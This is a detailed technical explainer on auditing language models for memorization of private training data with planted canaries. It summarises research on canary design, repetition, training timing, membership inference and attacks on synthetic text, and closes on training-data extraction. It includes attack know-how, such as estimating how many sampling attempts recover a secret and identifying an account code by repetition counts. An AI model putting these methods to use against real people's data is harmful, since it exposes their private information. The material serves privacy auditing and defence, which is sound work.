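Canaries made from held-out emails or ordinary openings use real private text, so repeating them puts customers at risk. The company can make the other kinds without copying anyone's message, although it needs word counts from the training data to find rare pairs.

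### Secrets designed to stand out

Developers who planted random sequences reported that their models memorized little, but other researchers kept extracting training text from such models. Panda and colleagues started from this contradiction. Their explanation is that people who attack a model report whatever was easiest to extract, whereas a random canary need not be especially easy to memorize.

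They therefore looked for secrets that would be easier for a model to memorize. Each of their 1,000 canaries was an ordinary text with a short secret at the end, usually a single token. The secret could be one of the rarest tokens in the data, part of a rare pair, the token to which the model gave the lowest probability of coming next, or a new token added to the model's vocabulary for the test. Training has never adjusted the numbers the model stores for a new token, so a little training on it leaves a clear trace.

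A simple attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, identified 49.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when the canaries used the new designs, but only 4.2% when they were random secrets. A developer who planted only random secrets would have reported a leak about one-twelfth the size.

Customers will never type a token that exists only for a test, so a high score for new tokens does not estimate how often phone numbers leak. Panda and colleagues wanted to measure the worst case, partly to check differential-privacy guarantees. New tokens also slightly damaged the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary conversations from 16.1 to 16.7.

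### Sampling text at a chosen temperature

Mitchell and colleagues wanted canaries that were unusual enough to stand out but still looked something like emails. They prompted Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to write internal emails for a large American energy company around the year 2000. The prompt described the kind of email but included none of the private emails. They then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words.

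To sample at temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", this gives:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones even out the differences. As the temperature grows without limit, all tokens approach equal probability, which gives random-token canaries.

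The effect is much larger across Gemma's vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens than across four candidates. Suppose 250,000 of those tokens would be absurd at this point, and each has a probability of one in a billion at a temperature of 1. The software then picks an absurd token about once in 4,000 tries. At a temperature of 3, "all" is only about 760 times as likely as any single absurd token, and the absurd tokens together have 99% of the probability.

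The canaries become less coherent as the sampling temperature rises. One email sampled at 0.8 plausibly reports that track maintenance will delay a propane delivery to Midland. At 1.5, the English is slightly off, with a reference to "chunkable, physical assets". At 2, the email starts sensibly but becomes incoherent after a sentence or two, and at 3 there is hardly any English after the subject line.

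### Detecting and reconstructing canaries in Enron emails

Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B for one pass over about 466,000 Enron emails, some of which they replaced with canaries. For each kind of canary, they planted 3,000 and withheld 3,000, and trained separate models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 copies of each planted canary. At ten copies, canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, which is more than most developers would want in a real product. All scores used only the first 60 tokens of a canary.

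The membership attack used the rise in log-likelihood described earlier, and the reconstruction attack used greedy decoding to generate the last ten tokens. The researchers counted how many endings were exactly right and how many were within one to five edits (token insertions, deletions or replacements). From each count they subtracted the number of successes on withheld canaries, because a model can sometimes guess the end of an ordinary sentence.

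High-temperature text was the easiest to detect at every repetition count. With fewer than 30 copies, random tokens were much harder to detect than their strangeness would suggest, even though a reader would find them similar to text sampled at a temperature of 3. Canaries sampled at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 were the easiest of any kind to reconstruct.

The two attacks work best on different kinds of text. The membership attack adds up small gains over 60 tokens, and a token that was very improbable before training can gain a lot. Exact reconstruction requires each right token to be the model's top choice. In an ordinary sentence, many of the right tokens are already close to the top, so training only has to move a few of them. With a random ending, training has to raise all ten tokens from very low ranks to first, and one wrong token can make the later ones wrong too.

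A high reconstruction score for moderate-temperature text is therefore weak evidence about account codes, which have no sentence to help the attacker guess them. Scores that allow errors are also of little use for codes, because an ending with five wrong tokens may still reveal the gist of an email, but a phone number with five wrong digits is useless. If the company cares about codes, it should plant codes and count exact matches.

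The choice of text can determine whether a test finds a problem. In another experiment, Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 3 1B with one copy of each canary and a very small amount of the random noise used in differential privacy. They set a threshold for worrying leakage, equivalent to catching 75% of members at a 25% false-positive rate. Only canaries sampled from a model exceeded it, so a developer who had planted only templates, held-out emails or rare pairs would not have found worrying leakage.

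### Why the strangest text is not always the best memorized

The fine-tuning method is part of the explanation. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers, LoRA trains one table of 4,000 by r numbers and another of r by 4,000, then adds their product to the original. At a *rank* r of 64, LoRA trains 512,000 numbers, and at rank 4 only 32,000. A low-rank adapter can change the model in only a few independent directions.

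In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 3 1B, the sampling temperature that made canaries easiest to detect rose with the adapter's rank. With ten copies of each canary, it was 0.8 to 1 at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, random-token canaries and all those sampled at a temperature above 1 scored close to the maximum on their measure of detectability.

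Other experiments fit this pattern. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on medical records that appeared ten times each. The model memorized almost none of them at LoRA rank 4 and nearly half at rank 1,024. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* compares text that resembles a model's pretraining data with text that doesn't. With LoRA and no differential privacy, a membership attack had an average AUC of 0.94 on the familiar text and 0.66 on the unfamiliar text. When all the weights were trained, the figures were 0.99 and 0.96. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because German Wikipedia articles leaked more under LoRA than English chat conversations did (0.82 against 0.51), despite being further from the pretraining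 data.

The rank-64 adapter on the 12B model should have had plenty of room to store the canaries. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports that adapters trained on random tokens stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter in a small model. It estimates that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at least 80 million bits. A random token from Gemma's vocabulary carries about 18 bits, so 3,000 canaries of 60 tokens carry about 3.2 million bits.

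Too little training is the more likely problem. Tan and colleagues trained their adapters on the same data more than a hundred times, while Gemma was trained on each canary between 1 and 30 times. A pretrained model also predicts random text poorly at first because it assigns high probability to ordinary language. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a sequence of 64 random tokens carried 704 bits of information, but Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode it before the adapter was trained. By their measure, the adapter had stored nothing until training removed the extra 364 bits.

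Removing the excess may not help the membership attack much either. From random canaries, the model presumably learns in part that some emails are gibberish, which raises the probability of withheld canaries as well as planted ones. The attack benefits only from the difference between the two. This is less of a problem for text sampled at a temperature of 3, because the model's predictions still influence each token a little.

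Panda and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference between adapter ranks 4 and 256 when they fine-tuned GPT-2 with differential privacy. But their secrets were usually one token long, and even a small adapter can presumably learn to expect one odd token. Mitchell and colleagues found that high-temperature text was easier to detect than rare pairs, but they repeated each pair 30 times to fill 60 tokens. Their result therefore doesn't show that high-temperature text works better than the original rare-pair design.

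### When the attacker sees only synthetic text

An attacker who sees only the synthetic emails that a company publishes can't look up a canary's probability under the model. To study this case, Meeus and colleagues planted canaries in three datasets: film-review excerpts, news articles, and pairs of sentences used to test logical reasoning. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately on each dataset, then had each resulting model write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

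The best attack on the synthetic text counts how often each word follows another in that text, and uses the counts to estimate how probable the canary is. It then compares this estimate with the average from the synthetic text of four reference models, two of which had trained on the canary. With 12 copies of each canary, the highest AUCs were 0.74 for the film reviews, 0.68 for the news and 0.77 for the sentence pairs. Attacks on the models themselves had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.999.

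These figures apply to a well-informed attacker, since training the reference models required the private data itself. The models learned to write text for a given label, such as "Sport", and the 0.77 also depended on giving the canaries their own label, "canary". Under the normal labels, the same kind of canary scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while held-out real text scored 0.72.

Synthetic text seldom repeats a canary at length. In the most easily detected example, a film review with an unlikely ending, the longest match was 52 of the canary's 296 characters and came from the repeated phrase "Embed from Getty Images". For most canaries, the evidence was a slight change in how often certain words appeared together. A developer who only searched the synthetic emails for copied passages would miss this change. The leak was still much weaker than from the model itself. Canaries had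 to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be equally detectable from synthetic text.

Very strange canaries work poorly for measuring what synthetic text leaks. As Meeus and colleagues raised the perplexity of their canaries, the attack on the model kept improving, but the attack on the synthetic text eventually fell to chance. A model may memorize a string of gibberish perfectly, but it is unlikely to produce anything similar when asked for a film review.

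The results can differ widely, as they do for the film reviews. The table gives the share of planted canaries that each attack detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Canary | Attack on the model | Attack on the synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out real review | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Improbable generated text | 97.2% | 4.2% |

The generated text looks far more vulnerable than the real reviews in one column and less vulnerable in the other. Some of the gap may be due to length, since the real reviews had 30 words and the generated canaries had 50. On the news articles, where both kinds had 50 words, they were almost equally vulnerable to each attack.

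The canary with an ordinary opening is meant to avoid this problem. The model is likely to write something like the opening, and the memorized ending may then follow. For the film reviews, with overall perplexity held constant, the AUC was 0.67 for wholly generated canaries, 0.74 for real text and 0.76 for canaries that switched from real to generated text after 30 words. For news, the best mixture scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 for generated text and 0.68 for real text. These gains are small, and at a 1% false-positive rate the mixtures did not score highest on either dataset.

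To test differential privacy with an attack on the model itself, Panda and colleagues recommend giving the canary a random opening. They found that random openings worked better than ordinary ones, because an ordinary opening already has natural continuations that compete with the secret. Random openings don't help when the attack uses synthetic text, because the model will almost never write the opening that the secret depends on.

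Mitchell and colleagues developed a stronger attack on synthetic text. They generated 100,000 emails with the fine-tuned Gemma model and trained a second copy of the original Gemma on them for five passes. They ran the usual membership attack on this second model, testing for the canaries planted in the first model's training data. The second model learns faint patterns spread over thousands of emails, including some that word-pair counts can't capture. At a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing catches 1% of members, the attack caught the following shares of the planted canaries.

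| Canary | 10 copies | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| Temperature 2 | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Temperature 3 | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary opening, unlikely ending | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Held-out Enron emails | 12.3% | not tested |
| Random tokens | 2.4% | not tested |

Counting word pairs caught only 1.5% of the canaries sampled at a temperature of 2, even with ten copies of each. The comparison is a little unfair to Meeus and colleagues because it left out the reference models that strengthen their attack.

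High-temperature text can therefore work as a canary for both kinds of attacker if it is repeated often enough. At three copies the order reverses and the most ordinary emails are the easiest to detect, though all the rates are so low that the differences mean less. Random tokens are a poor choice even at ten copies. A company that planted them and audited its synthetic emails would find almost nothing, even though a third of the canaries in another set were detectable in text from the same kind of model.

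### Worst cases and ordinary customers

If the company wants to estimate how bad the leakage could be, it should plant the text that leaks most under the attack it is worried about. For the contractor with the weights, that probably means emails generated at high temperature or rare tokens. The result is still only an estimate of the worst case, since someone may invent a more memorable canary, as Panda and colleagues did.

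To support a claim about ordinary customers, the company should plant emails that resemble theirs in wording, length and the kind of secret they contain. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that canaries closer to the private data may better reassure users about "data 'like theirs'". The planted secrets must also appear in training the same way customers' secrets do. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it makes a large difference whether the secret is already in the model's input.

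Mitchell and colleagues present sampling as a way to make canaries both natural and easy to identify, but the two properties may require different temperatures. An email sampled at 0.8 could pass for a real one, while one sampled at 2 stops making sense halfway through. If an attack detects a third of the canaries sampled at 2, the company can't conclude that a third of its customers are exposed. If it detects almost none of those sampled at 0.8, an unusual customer may still be at risk, such as one who pastes in a long error log or switches between three languages. Because one set of canaries may not measure the risk to both typical and unusual customers, a company that wants to make claims about both should plant a set for each and report the results separately.

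## Setting the context, repetition and timing of canaries

After writing its canary emails, the support company has to decide how to train on them. The code can appear in both the customer's question and the agent's reply, or only in the reply. The company also chooses how many copies of each canary to plant, when they appear in training, and how many other canaries to plant alongside them. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI varied all of these, and found that changing any one could raise a canary's exposure from a weak signal, or none, to the highest possible value.

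### Whether the question already contains the code

In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, to label each question with what the customer wants. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 56% to 93%. The researchers made each canary by adding an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code to an ordinary example. In one canary, Lane Keaton asks about a reverted top-up, and the reply contains the label, the name and the code 5224. Each run had 64 canaries. Their copies replaced ordinary questions, so the total stayed at 10,003 examples.

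As usual in this kind of fine-tuning, the loss covered only the reply. For a question x and a reply with tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

The question appears only to the right of the vertical bars, as context for the reply. Every canary had its code in the reply, so training always raised the probability of the code, and only the question varied. The table shows the three conditions for the code 2893, from a similar experiment on rewriting emails.

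| Condition | What the question contains | How the model can get the code right |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 2893 | Copy it |
| Encoded | 00101101001101, the same number in binary | Convert it, or remember it |
| Removed | The word "redacted" in brackets | Remember which code goes with this customer |

After training, the researchers removed the code from every question and ranked the correct code among all 10,000. Random ranking would give a median exposure of about 1, and a code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29.

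When the training questions had no code, median exposure rose from 3.95 after four appearances to 8.90 after eight and 13.29 after 16. When the code was visible, median exposure was only 1.18 after 64 appearances, which is close to chance.

The contrast was just as sharp in two other tasks. In the first, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, learned to answer questions about financial tables. Median exposure was 0.87 after 512 appearances with the code visible, but reached the maximum by 32 appearances with the code removed. The second task put the codes in screenshots and used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images. Median exposure was 1.39 after 128 appearances with the code visible, but reached the maximum after four with the code hidden.

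The likely reason is that pretrained models can already copy. Before any fine-tuning, two smaller Qwen3 models correctly repeated all 256 test codes in their prompts. If the code is in the prompt, the model gives the right digits a high probability from the start, so the loss on them is close to zero and training has little to correct. If the code is not there, four random digits add about 13.3 bits to the loss, and the model can reduce that only by linking the code to the customer's name or to something else in the question.

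This protection may not extend to pretraining, where the loss normally covers every token, so the model has to predict a code the first time it appears in a document. Schwarzschild and colleagues also suggest that a model that hasn't yet learned to copy might memorize even visible codes.

### Telling copying from recall

Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the code in the question with a different one to tell copying from recall. A model will output the new code if it is copying and the old code if it is recalling.

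The Banking77 models trained on visible codes gave the new code for all 64 canaries. The screenshot model gave the new code 91.2% of the time after 128 appearances and never gave the old code.

Encoded codes usually led to intermediate exposure. Besides binary, the email experiments used a fruit-word cipher in which each word depends on two neighbouring digits, so 2893 becomes "cherry apple kiwi cherry". After 64 appearances, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gave all 64 encoded training codes correctly. But neither model could convert any of 256 new binary codes, and they converted only four and five of the new fruit codes. When the researchers moved a familiar binary string into another canary's email, the models usually gave the code that belonged to the string. The models had mostly memorized which code went with which string, but they had also learned part of the conversion, because they got the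 first digit of a new binary code right more than 85% of the time.

Leakage from encoded codes also depends on the model. After 128 appearances of a binary code in a screenshot, median exposure across four models ranged from 2.71 to 14.29, the maximum possible. Real records contain similar partial clues, such as a username that includes a birth year, and a test on one model is a poor guide to how much another will leak from them.

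For the support company, the result turns on how its agents work. If customers quote their account codes and agents repeat them, the codes are visible in the training questions. If agents look the codes up in a database, the reply is the only place they appear, and the model has to memorize them to predict them. Canaries with visible codes would make the second group of customers look much safer than they are. The company should check how often each case occurs and plant both kinds of canary. (Codes that appear only in customers' questions need a separate test.)

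Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low exposure for visible codes does not guarantee privacy in general, because a model can still memorize codes that appear in encoded form.

### How many copies to plant

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as one of the strongest influences on memorization, but the number of copies a model needs varies widely. With the code removed from the training input, median exposure reached its maximum at these counts in the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues:

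| Model and task | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, screenshots | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, screenshots | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B, financial tables | 32 |

The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter screenshot model with a peak learning rate (the size of each training step) one-fortieth of the rate for the two smaller ones, so the table does not establish that larger models memorize less.

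Exposure can also jump suddenly as repetition increases. For Qwen3-14B it was 2.46 at 16 appearances and 13.29 at 32, so low exposure at one count is weak evidence that exposure will be low at twice that count. If some customers' signatures appear twenty times in the company's emails, the company should test canaries at counts both below and above twenty. Mitchell and colleagues note that repeated canaries can also measure the risk to secrets shared by small groups, such as a household with one account.

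A code can rank first well before the model outputs it. After 16 appearances, the 32-billion-parameter model ranked the right code above all 19,999 decoys in 199 of 216 cases, but greedy decoding produced it in only 73.

### Repetition in a larger corpus

Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with pretraining datasets. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied repetition at pretraining scale in *HUBBLE*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on web text alone and another on the same text with planted passages from books, biographies, chats and test questions.

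The researchers randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller collections used fewer levels. The texts with zero copies serve as matched controls. The researchers also removed web documents that overlapped with the longer planted texts, and dropped short planted texts that already occurred on the web. Otherwise, a text planted once might have appeared several times in the training data.

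The following table gives the AUC of a simple membership attack that flags the planted biographies with the lowest loss. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy is almost undetectable with this attack, and detection takes fewer copies in the larger model. Wei and colleagues stress that their tests set only a lower bound on what the models memorized.

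They also found that a larger corpus weakens memorization. With the same planted texts and the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every task when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive data with more text.

That advice assumes the extra text doesn't contain the same secrets. If the support company adds another five years of emails to its training set, many of the same customers' signatures will appear again. A larger web crawl may also contain more copies of a leaked phone number.

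A canary's share of the training data can't be compared directly between pretraining and fine-tuning, either. Sixteen appearances among 10,003 bank questions are a much larger share than 16 copies of a short biography among 100 billion tokens, yet both led to strong memorization. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the learning rate, which peaked at 0.0004 for the Hubble models and was 0.0000025 for most of the bank-question runs.

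### What the attacker knows about the person

The planted biographies describe invented people. One describes Dora Sloan, an American diver born in Phoenix, and gives her university, date of birth, email address and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues tried to recover each detail with different amounts of background knowledge. Their best-informed attacker had the whole biography except that detail. Others had only the text before it, only the name and nationality, or only the name. In some tests the model chose from 10 candidates (15 for email addresses), and in others it generated the answer.

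When the attacker had the most surrounding text, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens were close to 100% accurate at just 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the name. A test that always supplies the original wording therefore measures the risk from someone who already has most of the record. For the support company, that might be a former employee with an old copy of an email. A stranger with only a customer's name would probably recover much less.

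Some correct answers don't come from memorization. Models that had never trained on the biographies could often guess a person's nationality from the name. The invented people had plausible combinations of details, so a model could also guess nationality from birthplace. These guesses would inflate the apparent leakage if the researchers had no biographies left out of training, or models trained on none of them, for comparison.

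The kind of detail matters too. The models revealed email addresses under every form of the attack, even though the addresses came late in the biography. Given only a name and nationality, they could pick most details from a list almost perfectly at high repetition counts, but got occupations right less than half the time. They could generate the random identifier, the detail most like an account code, when the prompt contained all the preceding text. They couldn't generate it from the name alone, and tended to continue with a generic sentence instead. A canary test with one kind of secret therefore can't show the risk for every kind.

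Canaries repeated as exact copies can understate the risk from an attacker who has only a person's name. Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that were reworded for each repetition. When the attacker had all the surrounding text, accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 100% with exact copies to 89% with paraphrases. But when the attacker had only the name, the model trained on paraphrases revealed more than the one trained on exact copies at high repetition counts. Varied wording seems to teach the model the fact itself and tie it less closely to one passage. If a customer's phone number appears in twenty differently worded emails, the company should vary the wording of its canaries too.

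### When the canary appears in training

The learning rate often changes during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared a constant rate with cosine decay, which starts high and falls along a smooth curve. They planted eight copies of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of the bank questions, with these median exposures at the end:

| Placement | Constant rate | Decaying rate |
|---|---|---|
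| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, later canaries have an advantage because less training follows to overwrite them. With a decaying rate, late canaries arrive when each step barely changes the weights, and these small steps also erase less of what the model learned early. The decaying schedule started at 0.000005, twice the constant rate. Assuming it fell to zero, its average was about 1.9 times the constant rate in the first fifth of training, equal to it in the middle fifth, and about one-fifteenth of it in the last. The exposure scores follow the same pattern, with the two schedules nearly equal in the middle.

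This comparison doesn't isolate the shape of the schedule because the starting rates differed. The screenshot experiments isolate it better because both schedules had the same peak rate. In those experiments, late placement raised exposure under the constant rate and lowered it under the decaying rate, for all four models and in every repetition.

Forgetting is only part of the explanation. The researchers also measured each group of screenshot canaries shortly after its last appearance, so the model had about the same time to forget each one. Later canaries still scored higher under the constant rate. *Position* makes a related point about pretraining.

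A 2026 paper on training dynamics reports that memorization depends on more than repetition and recency, and that models memorize text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. One suggested reason is that earlier in training, a model lacks the language skills to store a passage word for word.

Spacing also affected exposure. When each screenshot canary appeared twice under the decaying learning rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had higher median exposure if the appearances were 125 updates apart than if they were 16 apart. This may be because the wider gap put the first appearance earlier, when the learning rate was higher.

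In the Hubble models, text planted early in pretraining was the least memorized by the end, even though the learning rate decayed during training. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with all the planted text in one part of pretraining. The model that saw it only in the first quarter had not memorized it by the end, while the one that saw it only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model with copies spread throughout. Checkpoints showed that memorization rose while the model was still seeing copies and faded after they stopped, even for texts with 256 copies.

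The length of training probably explains much of the difference from the bank questions. After the first quarter, the Hubble model had another 36,000 updates, compared with about 250 after the first fifth of the bank questions. The Hubble model's learning rate also never fell below a tenth of its peak, so late text could still affect the model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) partly explains the fading. In the Pythia family of open models, other training examples pushed the weights in directions that conflicted with memorized duplicates, which is why those texts needed so many copies.

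Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. That seems reasonable for a long pretraining run like theirs, but it could make the leak worse in a short fine-tuning run with a decaying learning rate. The support company should place its canaries wherever its real emails fall in the training order. If it shuffles the emails, it should place the canaries at random too.

### How canaries affect one another

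A developer can save money by planting many canaries in one run, but the canaries may change one another's scores. When Schwarzschild and colleagues planted 64 bank-question canaries with four copies each, the median exposure was 3.36. When they planted canaries with four copies alongside others with 16, 32 or 64, those with four reached the maximum of 13.29. A developer would therefore report a modest leak from four copies after planting only the first set, but after planting the second would report that four copies are enough for the model to rank most codes first.

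The second design also had more canary examples in total: 1,856, or about 19% of the training data, compared with 256, or about 3%, in the first. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of highly repeated neighbours from that of having more canary examples and fewer ordinary questions.

In another experiment, researchers kept the totals fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B on two groups of 64 canaries, with eight copies of each canary, and changed only the second group's timing. When the second group finished just before the first instead of just after, exposure rose for 86% of the first group's canaries, with a median increase of 4.77.

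To test whether the model had simply become familiar with the format, Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the second group's 512 examples with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. Median exposure in the first group was 1.16, compared with 1.91 with no second group and 7.21 with the repeated one. Perhaps the model learns from repeated canaries that a name helps predict a code, which it can't learn from canaries that appear only once. This was a single training run, though, and the researchers don't claim to have found the mechanism.

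The Hubble models were trained on many kinds of planted text, and interference among them could undermine the results. *Train Once, Answer All* takes the same approach further by combining many pretraining experiments in one run.

That 2025 paper includes a canary test with secrets of 1, 8 and 32 tokens, repeated 1, 4 or 16 times. Wei and colleagues also trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with planted text from only one domain (copyright, privacy or test questions), to check whether the domains interfere with each other. Each model matched the combined model's results in its own domain, so the researchers concluded that there is very little interference.

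This is consistent with the OpenAI result, because the check compared whole domains and can't show whether one biography affects another. There are signs that similar texts do affect each other. Models trained on some of the biographies gave higher probability to biographies they had never seen. In one set of test questions, many items shared the same first sentence. Models trained with planted text answered more than half of the unplanted items correctly, while models without it got almost none right. Wei and colleagues judged this set unsuitable for measuring dilution.

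Privacy auditors use "interference" in a slightly different sense. In a one-run audit, the tester includes each canary with probability one half, trains a single model and guesses which canaries were in the data. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a canary's own inclusion raises its score and how much that rise varies with the choice of other canaries. This variation acts as noise and makes membership harder to detect.

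IBIS, a method from Dagréou and colleagues, starts with training examples that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on one another's. It then adjusts them so that the model's internal representations of them overlap as little as possible. The researchers tested it on image classifiers, not language models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, penalizing overlap cut interference about tenfold and raised the true-positive rate from 11% to 31% at a 5% false-positive rate. Randomly chosen training images stayed at 5%, no better than guessing, so the 31% applies to specially designed canaries, not ordinary images.

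The three experiments differ in ways that could explain their results.

| | Bank questions | Hubble models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Short fine-tuning run | Pretraining on 100 billion tokens | Training from scratch |
| Planted share of the data | 3% or 19% of examples | 0.08% of tokens | About 1% of images |
| Similarity of planted items | Same format | Different domains | Designed to overlap little |
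| What changed | Copies of the other canaries | Presence of other domains | Which other canaries were included |
| Effect | Much higher exposure | Little or none | Noisier membership scores |

Interference can therefore raise or lower a result. In the bank questions, the presence of all the other canaries raised the general level of memorization. Familiarity with the format can't explain that rise by itself, because it doesn't indicate which random code is right. In a one-run audit, familiarity can raise the scores of included and excluded canaries alike, which makes them harder to tell apart.

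The support company could reduce this interference by varying the canaries' format and keeping them to a small share of its emails. But real customers' emails also resemble one another, and many repeat the same signatures, so removing all interference would make the test cleaner but might make it less realistic.

### What an audit has to state

Schwarzschild and colleagues ask auditors to report the training and test conditions along with the scores. For a reader to interpret a canary result, the audit should give at least the following:

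- where the secret appeared in each training example, and which tokens the loss covered
- what the test prompt contained, with separate results for the original secret, no secret and a substituted one
- the number of copies of each canary, whether their wording varied, and the size of the training set
- where the copies fell, how far apart they were, and how much training followed the last one
- the learning rate throughout training and the total number of updates
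- the number of other canaries, their repetition counts, how similar they were, and their share of the data
- the model, its size, and whether training changed all the weights or only an adapter

The support company might report that it planted 200 canaries, with eight differently worded copies of each, among 400,000 emails. It might add that each canary's code appeared only in the agent's reply, that it scattered the copies at random through one pass of 6,250 updates while the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to zero, and that it planted no other canaries. A reader could then calculate that canaries made up 0.4% of the emails and see that the result doesn't cover a customer whose code appears in fifty emails, or one whose emails all arrive in a later round of training.

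## Testing whether text can be extracted

After training its model on the canaries, the support company can rank the planted codes by probability, but it also needs to know whether the model will output them. Tests of this kind go back to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which describes an attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2 and checked 1,800 that looked suspicious, for example because the model gave them a high probability although a file-compression program could barely shrink them. OpenAI helped them confirm that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 were non-news texts that named individuals, and 16 contained private people's contact details.

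The researchers considered 604 a severe undercount. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later reported 165,628 different memorized 50-token strings from the same model. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each text in the first attack was 256 tokens long and could contain up to 207 overlapping 50-token strings.

### Completing a training passage

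Many of the passages extracted from GPT-2 were hard to reproduce. The researchers had obtained 273 of them by prompting the model with five to ten tokens of web text, but none of those prompts reliably produced the same passage again. Nearly all the passages reappeared when the prompt included all the text that came before the memorized part.

The standard test, *discoverable extraction*, prompts the model with text from its training data. The tester splits a passage of that data into two parts, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the first part and checks whether greedy decoding produces exactly the second. Developers often publish the result when they release a model. An outsider usually can't run this test because it requires text from the training data, but a fraudster who knows a company's reply template is in a similar position to the tester.

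Greedy decoding can miss the most probable continuation, as the earlier example of the code 28 showed. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give a real case from Pythia 12B. The correct token was the most probable at 49 of the 50 steps but only the second most probable at the other, so greedy decoding failed to reproduce the ending. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step gave a 16.2% chance of producing the whole ending, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that attacks based on greedy decoding leave around 90% of partially memorized training data unexplored.

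To allow for repeated attempts, suppose that each one succeeds with probability q. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For that chance to be at least p, the attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 4 | 14 |
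| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | 693,147 | about 2.3 million |

The tester can calculate q without making these attempts, by running the model once over the full text and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the ending. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched.

One success is enough if the attacker can check it, for example by calling a phone number. Account codes are harder to check because the login page blocks the attacker after five guesses. The attacker may still be able to identify the right code by how often the model repeats it. Suppose a six-digit code has a q of 0.001 and the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other codes. In 3,000 attempts, the right code comes up three times on average. Four or five wrong codes will come up twice, but almost certainly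 none will come up three times.

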